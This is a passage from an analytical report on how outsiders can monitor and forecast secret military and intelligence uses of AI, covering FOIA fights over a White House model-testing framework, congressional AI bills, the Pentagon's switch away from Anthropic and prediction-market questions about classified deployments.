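Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 had the broadest effect. Intelligence officials acknowledged that secrecy about the scale of NSA surveillance had damaged public trust, and their agencies promised to disclose more, according to Just Security's *Bringing Transparency to National Security Uses of Artificial Intelligence*. A 2015 law then required officials to review the secret surveillance court's important opinions for possible release.

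Two companies acted faster. Google announced about three months after Gizmodo's report that it would not renew its Project Maven contract, and Microsoft disabled some services for the Israeli military about seven weeks after the Guardian's. Both companies were under pressure from their employees, and neither had to reveal a military secret to withdraw.

Other disclosures haven't led to comparable action. The Pentagon had still not published its Minab findings nine months after the strike. The Israeli army disputed the officers' account of Lavender and hasn't said publicly that it will stop using such programs. Ahmad Zaidan, the journalist whom SKYNET had flagged, lost his lawsuit because he couldn't link the program's results to a kill list.

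These are only a few well-known cases, so they can't show how often disclosure works. They suggest that outsiders are most likely to prompt action when someone other than the military can act and needs only to know that the work exists. Evidence of a purchase, or of a unit using the system, may be enough for a company's staff to object. A court or an inspector looking into a death usually needs evidence about the decision that led to it, which outsiders rarely have.

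### The model-testing framework

Records requests can fail even when the requester sues quickly. In August 2026 the administration completed a voluntary framework for reviewing advanced AI models before companies release them. It had still not published the framework in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026), in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, explained the group's concern that the executive branch is choosing which companies may release products, without legislation or congressional oversight. The government soon handed over 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, welcomed the speed but said the pages revealed the framework only "very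 partly".

A joint court filing on 15 September then narrowed the request to four kinds of record:

- the framework's text
- the terms given to companies that join an associated clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE
- documents identifying the "trusted partners"
- the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse

On 30 October the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director replied for itself and three other defendants. It withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides.

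Observers still learned something from the refusal, because the government listed the documents it was withholding. The list includes a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it under Exemption 1 (classified information), Exemption 3 (information that other laws protect) and Exemption 5 (internal advice). Exemption 5 normally protects advice given before a decision, not a policy already in force. If the July document is the final framework, Protect Democracy has a good argument against that exemption, though the other two might still keep the text secret.

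The framework covers testing before release, so its text might reveal nothing about how a military unit uses AI. But a government that withholds every page of a voluntary testing scheme is unlikely to be more open about targeting software.

### What the government could publish itself

The surveillance court's published opinions usually describe the surveillance, any breaches of the rules and the legal reasoning, sometimes with operational details blacked out. An article in Just Security proposed similar declassification reviews for AI inventories, policies, legal memoranda and risk assessments. If the deletions made a document unintelligible, the agency would write an unclassified summary. The proposal predates the 2024 national security memorandum on AI but doesn't depend on it.

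The comparison is imperfect because no outside judge has to write anything before a unit starts using targeting software. In an important surveillance case, a judge has to write an opinion, which gives officials a document to review. Officials would have a similar document for AI only if Congress required a written assessment of each important system.

Under Executive Order 13526, anyone may also ask an agency to review a particular document for declassification. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) oversees agencies' compliance with the order. Its director can require an agency to declassify information that it classified improperly, though the agency can appeal to the president.

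GAO found in 2022 that the Pentagon's initial AI inventory left out classified activities, and officials said later phases would include them. The inventories remain secret. Toh and Ayoub want the military to publish unclassified summaries, and suggest linking descriptions of high-risk systems to the purchase records. Unclassified AI spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects by 2023, so the Pentagon could probably publish a long list without declassifying anything.

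The Justice Department's one-page public inventory for 2022 listed only one FBI use, a program for analysing crime tips, and left out face recognition, which the FBI had used for almost a decade. NAIAC notes that GAO still found the department had met all the inventory requirements, because the department could decide for itself which uses were too sensitive to list. NAIAC proposed that agencies document each omission, get their chief AI officer's approval and submit the decision to oversight. The same method could replace the Defense Department's blanket exemption with a separate decision on each use.

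### What Congress requires, and what the new bills would add

The law already requires some useful reports. Under the 2026 defence act, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. Basumallik and colleagues explain that each notice must be unclassified, identify the weapon, and give the reason for the waiver and its expected duration, although the Pentagon may attach a secret annex. A monitoring body could request the Pentagon's own copies under FOIA.

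An absence of waiver notices would be hard to interpret. The directive requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons, but if officials decide that a weapon doesn't need the review, there is nothing to waive and so no notice. The Pentagon disclosed in 2019 that no weapon had ever needed the review, and in 2023 it declined to say whether that was still true.

The same act requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems by January 2028, but only those with at least 500 users a year. Tidemark has 40 users at one headquarters, so the rule would not cover it, even though it could influence which boats the Navy boards. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have very few users.

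The U.S. Senate's *HALO Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, would go much further. It would require the Pentagon to send six congressional committees after-action reports twice a year on significant uses of AI in operations, with a detailed account of any incident that killed or injured civilians. If the bill had been law in February, the Pentagon would probably have had to describe Maven's part in the Minab strike.

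Its record-keeping rules are narrower. The Pentagon would have to save target-selection data, the system's decision logic and operators' actions, but only for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. Pentagon lawyers could argue that Maven, which recommends targets but fires nothing, isn't a weapon. Then there might be no logs to support an after-action report.

The bill would also create a central record of weapon failures and incidents under the Pentagon's weapons-testing office. Toh and Ayoub note that Defense Secretary Hegseth halved that office's staff, although it oversees 268 systems, so Congress would have to pay for more people. The reporting section doesn't require public versions of the reports, so outsiders would depend on committees to release what they learned.

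*Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (2026), from Senator Schiff's office, says the bill takes its whistleblower protections from the 2024 memorandum on AI. The White House had rescinded that memorandum three days before Schiff introduced the bill. The protections would cover anyone who develops or uses AI for military or intelligence purposes and would include confidential ways to report concerns.

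Other military bills mainly restrict particular uses. The *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026), from Senator Slotkin's office, lists bans on AI launching nuclear weapons and on domestic mass surveillance. The bill would also bar autonomous lethal strikes without human authorisation. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would require senior approval for some "high-consequence actions", according to the trade outlet MeriTalk.

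The three most prominent AI bills in December concern developers. Hashim and colleagues describe the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, as the strongest because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. An evaluator at OpenAI could learn much about a model's abilities, but little about how a military unit uses it if OpenAI can't see that use.

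Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January will lapse, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. The yearly defence act is a better route because Congress nearly always passes it. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the House had passed its 2027 version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. An earlier subcommittee draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a Pentagon program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

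### Would monitoring help adversaries?

Facts that are harmless separately can reveal a secret when combined. Under Executive Order 13526, officials can therefore classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something that meets the standard for classification. Critics can reasonably object that a public register would save an enemy the work of combining such facts.

For example, a contract might show that Tidemark uses ships' broadcast positions, and a résumé might show which headquarters runs Tidemark. A smuggler who saw both facts in one entry would know where to switch off their ship's signal.

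As with ICWATCH's collection of résumés, China or Russia would probably learn little from a register, but a smuggling gang could learn more. That risk is a good reason to leave out the data feed and the headquarters, but a weak reason to hide the purchase.

Some weaknesses also endanger civilians. If Tidemark often mistook fishing boats for smugglers, the monitoring body could give the technical details to an inspector general and tell the public only that it had reported a safety problem.

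### Would agencies close the sources?

Governments sometimes remove data from public view, as China did with its procurement data and US defence intelligence agencies did with their contracts in 2007. Outsiders usually can't tell whether monitoring caused a particular removal.

The risk is greatest with Chinese tenders, because foreign researchers have no practical way to make the PLA publish them. US law requires agencies to report much of their spending. The Stop Secret Spending Act requires the government to publish the total spending that is exempt, and that total should rise if agencies withdrew many more records.

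A monitoring body can limit the harm from records being removed by copying a whole source before publishing anything based on it. It can also test the objection that publication causes removals by comparing how often records disappear before and after a major report. If removals rise sharply only among the contracts the report used, the objection is probably right about that source. The body might then delay publication or describe the records without identifying them. But a source is no use for oversight if nobody ever publishes findings from it for fear of losing it.

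### Would the visible uses look like the important ones?

The objection that a register could mislead readers is harder to answer. Anyone who relied on the Justice Department's 2022 inventory would have thought that the FBI used AI mainly to sort tips. Similarly, if a register had 150 entries about purchases and four about decisions, readers might conclude that AI rarely affects decisions, when the difference actually arises because contracts are easier to find than target files.

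The body could organise the register by military task instead of by source. It would start with a list of tasks, including choosing targets, intercepting communications, cyber operations and supply, and write "no public evidence" beside any task for which it had none. Readers would see which tasks lacked public evidence, but not how much AI was used for them. A committee could ask the Pentagon how many AI systems on classified networks support each task. The Pentagon might be able to publish those totals without naming any system.

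### Britain and Israel

Some of these methods work less well in countries that publish fewer records. Britain's Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover MI5, MI6 or the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and it exempts information about them that other public bodies hold. The act does cover the Ministry of Defence, but the ministry can withhold information if releasing it would harm defence and the public interest favours secrecy.

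Members of Parliament can put written questions to ministers and publish the answers. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee can see secret material, but the prime minister can keep sensitive passages out of its public reports. A British monitoring body would therefore depend more on finding MPs willing to ask precise questions.

In Israel, the freedom of information law excludes military intelligence, the Mossad and the Shin Bet security service. Journalists must also submit many security stories to a military censor before publication, so a lack of Israeli press coverage is weak evidence that a program doesn't exist. Toh and Ayoub note that the army has acknowledged using "modern data technologies" to find possible targets. But the details have come mainly from officers who spoke to reporters.

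The levels of claim and the tests for independent sources apply in both countries. Observers can also learn about a government's use of AI through its foreign suppliers, as Microsoft's business records provided information about Israel's use of the company's cloud. A researcher in London who gets no answer from GCHQ can still look for the agency's American suppliers in US contracts, job advertisements and court files.

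## Using the evidence to forecast secret AI use

A monitoring body's dated register would also help forecasters estimate how many secret uses of AI already exist that nobody has reported, and predict which models armed forces and intelligence agencies will adopt next, and when.

### Estimating what nobody has reported yet

Secret uses of AI often become public only after a delay, so counts of recent uses are usually too low. The basic correction is to divide the number of known uses by the share that normally becomes public in the time that has passed. If half of past uses became public within a year, four known uses from the past year suggest about eight in all (4 ÷ 0.5).

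Eight is probably still too low, because recent uses have had less time to come out. If the chance of disclosure rises steadily from zero to 50% over the year after a use, the average use from the past year has had only a 25% chance of coming out so far, so the four known uses suggest a total of about sixteen. Forecasters can avoid this mistake by correcting each month's count separately.

Luck matters too when the numbers are this small. Even if every use had a 50% chance of becoming public, outsiders could easily know of four uses when the true total was six or twelve. If there were sixteen uses, they would learn of four or fewer only about 4% of the time.

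Actual reporting delays have ranged from days to years. Axios and the Wall Street Journal reported Claude's use in the capture of Maduro 41 days after the raid. For Claude's use in the Iran war, the delay was at most nine days, because Anthropic's complaint of 9 March already cited press reports. The Israeli officers' account of Lavender appeared about six months after the war in Gaza began. The Israeli army used a similar tool in May 2021, and the Guardian reported it almost three years later.

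Recent cases make the delay between use and disclosure look shorter than it is. Any use from 2026 that outsiders already know about must have come out within a year, while the slower disclosures haven't happened yet. Older cases are a better guide to long delays, but conditions may have changed since. If prosecutions frightened sources and halved the share of uses that came out within a year, a forecaster who still used the old share would conclude that secret use had halved, even if it hadn't changed. A lawsuit that released many old records at once could make secret use appear to rise when it hadn't.

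The correction also leaves out uses that never surface. Suppose that half of the uses that eventually come out do so within a year, but 40% of all uses never come out. The estimate of eight then becomes about thirteen. If 90% never come out, it becomes eighty. Known cases can't show what share of uses stays secret, for the same reason they can't show how many uses reporters missed.

Forecasters also have to define "public". The Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced its contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI on 14 July 2025, but The Intercept published details from the contracts in September 2026, 14 months later. A register should therefore record when each use began, when outsiders learned of it and exactly what they learned. After several years, forecasters could use those dates to correct roughly for uses that take time to become public. Until then, they should give a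 wide range and state their assumptions about uses that never become public.

### How frontier models reached US classified networks

Forecasting adoption starts with what has already happened. The table covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models.

| Date | Event | Days since the previous event | When outsiders learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 November 2024 | Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announce that Claude is available on Palantir's Impact Level 6 system | – | The same day |
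| 14 July 2025 | The Pentagon announces four prototype contracts | 249 | The same day |
| 3 January 2026 | US forces very likely use Claude in the Maduro raid | 173 | 41 days later |
| 27 February 2026 | OpenAI agrees to an amendment for classified networks | 55 | The next day |
| 1 May 2026 | The Pentagon lists eight companies with agreements for classified networks | 63 | The same day |

Claude was used in a named operation 422 days, or about 14 months, after its availability was announced. OpenAI's classified amendment came 228 days after the July 2025 announcement. The last two gaps in the table are much shorter than the first two, but this is weak evidence that adoption is speeding up, because the events differ in type and the Pentagon, in a dispute with Anthropic, had an unusual reason to sign other suppliers quickly in early 2026.

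The starting date is also uncertain. When Anthropic and Palantir announced their partnership, they said Claude had become accessible "earlier this month". But Anthropic said in July 2025 that its first federal deployments, in national security, had begun more than a year before. Some use therefore began at least three months before the partnership was announced, though perhaps not on a classified network.

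#### Which public signal came first

The earliest useful signal differed between companies. For Claude on Palantir's system, it was the companies' press release. For OpenAI, it was a job advertisement for someone to build secure facilities, which had appeared by August 2025, about seven months before the company's classified agreement. The advertisement showed that OpenAI was moving toward classified work but gave little idea of when that work would begin.

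News reports about xAI and Google came before the Pentagon's official list. Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* reported that xAI had already signed a classified deal when OpenAI reached its own, but the Pentagon didn't list xAI's owner, SpaceX, until May. The Information reported Google's negotiations on 16 April, 11 days before Google signed and 15 days before the official list.

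A Pentagon official gave a vaguer hint, telling Fortune that the department wanted AI tools at "all classification levels" but declining to discuss timing. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) reported this on 11 April, 20 days before the list appeared.

The Defense Department delays publishing contract records by 90 days, so a record of OpenAI's February amendment should have appeared in contract databases around 28 May, four weeks after the official list. Forecasters can use these records to check an agreement, but they will usually learn of a large one sooner from the press or the company.

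#### From an agreement to actual use

The War Department gave no availability dates in its May list, but in June the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in a sworn statement that Grok was in use in Maven. His statement came about four months after the press reported xAI's agreement.

*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters on 10 September that Maven's users had liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Anthropic's models and found Grok "way faster" than both. Michael had a motive to praise the replacements, but he had less reason to invent their presence on Maven, because Maven's users could contradict him. OpenAI's models therefore probably reached Maven's users within 195 days of the February agreement. The interval may be much shorter, because Michael also said that Maven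 had moved off Claude "months ago".

The unclassified platform GenAI.mil offers a cleaner measurement of the delay between announcement and availability. OpenAI announced on 9 February that it was adding ChatGPT to the platform, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). Staff could use it from 31 August, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). The wait was 203 days, even though the platform was already running Google's Gemini.

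These intervals allow a rough forecast of when Gemini would reach users on classified networks. Google signed its agreement on 27 April 2026, so if Gemini took 195 days to reach users, it would have arrived by 8 November. This forecast rests on only two or three cases, and when Michael praised ChatGPT and Grok on Maven in September, he did not say that Gemini was there. A reasonable estimate is that there is about a 70% chance that staff could use Gemini on at least one classified network by early December.

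Agreements may also cover only part of the government. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says in an update of 2 March that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. Yet OpenAI has advertised for staff to work with the NSA and other intelligence agencies. A forecaster could reasonably expect the company to seek such an agreement, but shouldn't infer from the department's February deal that the NSA is a customer.

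### Writing a question that somebody can settle

A forecasting question needs a deadline, a precise event and a rule for deciding whether the event happened. Here is a bad question about a secret matter:

> Will the NSA be using OpenAI by the end of 2027?

"Using" could mean anything from buying a licence to acting on a model's answer. "OpenAI" could include a model that Microsoft supplies. If nobody outside the NSA knows the answer on the deadline, the question doesn't explain what to do. A better version is longer:

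> By 11:59 p.m. Washington time on 31 December 2027, will OpenAI, a named US official, a court or a government auditor have publicly stated that NSA staff used an OpenAI model for work on a classified network? Use through another supplier counts, but contracts, security approvals and tests do not.

Anyone with the public record could settle this version of the question, but the answer depends on whether the use becomes public as well as whether it happens. If there is a 70% chance that the NSA will use the model in time and a 30% chance that a listed source will then confirm it by the deadline, the chance of a Yes is 21% (0.7 × 0.3), ignoring mistaken statements. Forecasters should publish both the 70% and the 21% so that readers don't mistake the 21% for the chance of secret use.

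### Real questions and how they fared

In February 2026 a user of Manifold, a play-money prediction market, opened a question titled *What will happen between Anthropic and the Pentagon?* One option was that Pentagon staff would have access to another company's language model on classified networks by 1 July. A trader argued that Gemini on GenAI.mil already qualified. The question's creator disagreed because that version could handle only unclassified information, and added a rule that the model must be both approved and available for classified work.

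In the same discussion, the creator described a route to classified use that many forecasters might have missed. The creator had found a Microsoft notice that the company's Azure version of OpenAI's models was cleared for classified use, and thought the Pentagon would most likely use that version. Four days before OpenAI's announcement, Fortune (2026) had described OpenAI, Google and xAI as working only in unclassified environments. The notice and the Fortune report could both be true, since the Pentagon may not have deployed the product that Microsoft had clearance to offer.

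Traders put the chance of a Yes at 97%. The May list of agreements would not have met the rule for a Yes, but Stanley's June statement about Grok in Maven supported a Yes before the deadline.

The option on whether the Pentagon would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk was harder to resolve. It resolved Yes after Defense Secretary Hegseth announced the decision on social media. Anthropic then said the government had not "formally adopted" the designation, and the creator asked moderators to undo the result. The new rule required a report that officials had filed the legal paperwork, and a later copy of the Manifold page shows the option open again at 97%. In another Manifold market, even after a court had issued an injunction against the designation, traders were still arguing about whether it met the rules.

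A question on the site Accrue had a different flaw, an ambiguous resolution rule. *Anthropic’s “supply chain risk” designation removed by...?* would resolve Yes if a competent authority nullified "the designation", including through a final court ruling. But the Pentagon had acted under two laws, and Reuters reported that one court ruled for Anthropic in August and another upheld the blacklisting in September. Traders could therefore disagree about whether the designation had been removed. The question needed to specify which law it meant and whether a ruling still open to appeal would count.

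Polymarket's *Will Anthropic make a deal with the Pentagon by...?* (2026) defined a deal much more carefully. An official announcement of a deal would count even if the deal took effect later. Anthropic's inclusion in a general purchasing agreement would not count, nor would continued use of Claude during the phase-out. A court victory would count only if it came with a restored or new contract.

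In May, traders put the chance of a deal by 30 June at 25%. Neither side announced one, and the Pentagon was still removing Claude in September, so the public evidence suggests there was no deal by the deadline. The 25% estimate may still have been reasonable, because events with a 25% chance fail to happen three times out of four.

Even here, a secret NSA agreement signed during the question's period could have met the main condition without traders ever finding out. The question covered any commercial agreement that let Defense Department employees use Anthropic's models, and the NSA is part of that department. Breaking Defense mentioned reports that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban.

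### How published forecasts compare with events

The published forecasts below cover weeks or months, not years. Some come from officials and companies that had partial control over the result.

| Forecast or target | Date | What had happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manifold traders: 97% that another company's model would be available on classified networks by 1 July | Around the end of February | Stanley described Grok as running in Maven in June |
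| Pentagon: remove Anthropic's products within 180 days | 5 March | About 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September, nine days after the deadline |
| Stanley: more than a month before the move away from Claude could start | 17 March | Maven had moved "months ago" by September |
| Polymarket traders: 25% chance of a deal between Anthropic and the Pentagon by 30 June | May | Neither side had announced a deal |
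| OpenAI: ChatGPT on GenAI.mil in "early July" | 16 June | It arrived on 31 August |
| Michael: an appeals court ruling within a month or two | 10 September | The court ruled 15 days later |

Both delivery dates that outsiders can check slipped. Konkel and Kelley (2026), in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*, reported the company's forecast that the launch was two or three weeks away, but it took eleven. Michael expected the last 10% of the move away from Claude to finish by the end of September, but we can't tell from his statement whether it did. Forecasters should treat an official date as an early estimate unless the system is already working in tests.

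Stanley's forecast of "more than a month," in Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026), was too loose to be very useful. It would have been correct whether the move had started after five weeks or five years. He could have made it testable by also giving a latest date.

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, judged it very unlikely that Anthropic would win a defence contract worth $100 million as the main contractor before 2027. It cited the Pentagon's hostility and thought such a contract would most plausibly come from the intelligence agencies, particularly the NSA. No such award was public by early December 2026, so the forecast looked likely to be correct. But intelligence agencies' contracts generally don't appear in public databases. If the NSA had signed one without announcing it, outsiders would probably still score the forecast as correct.
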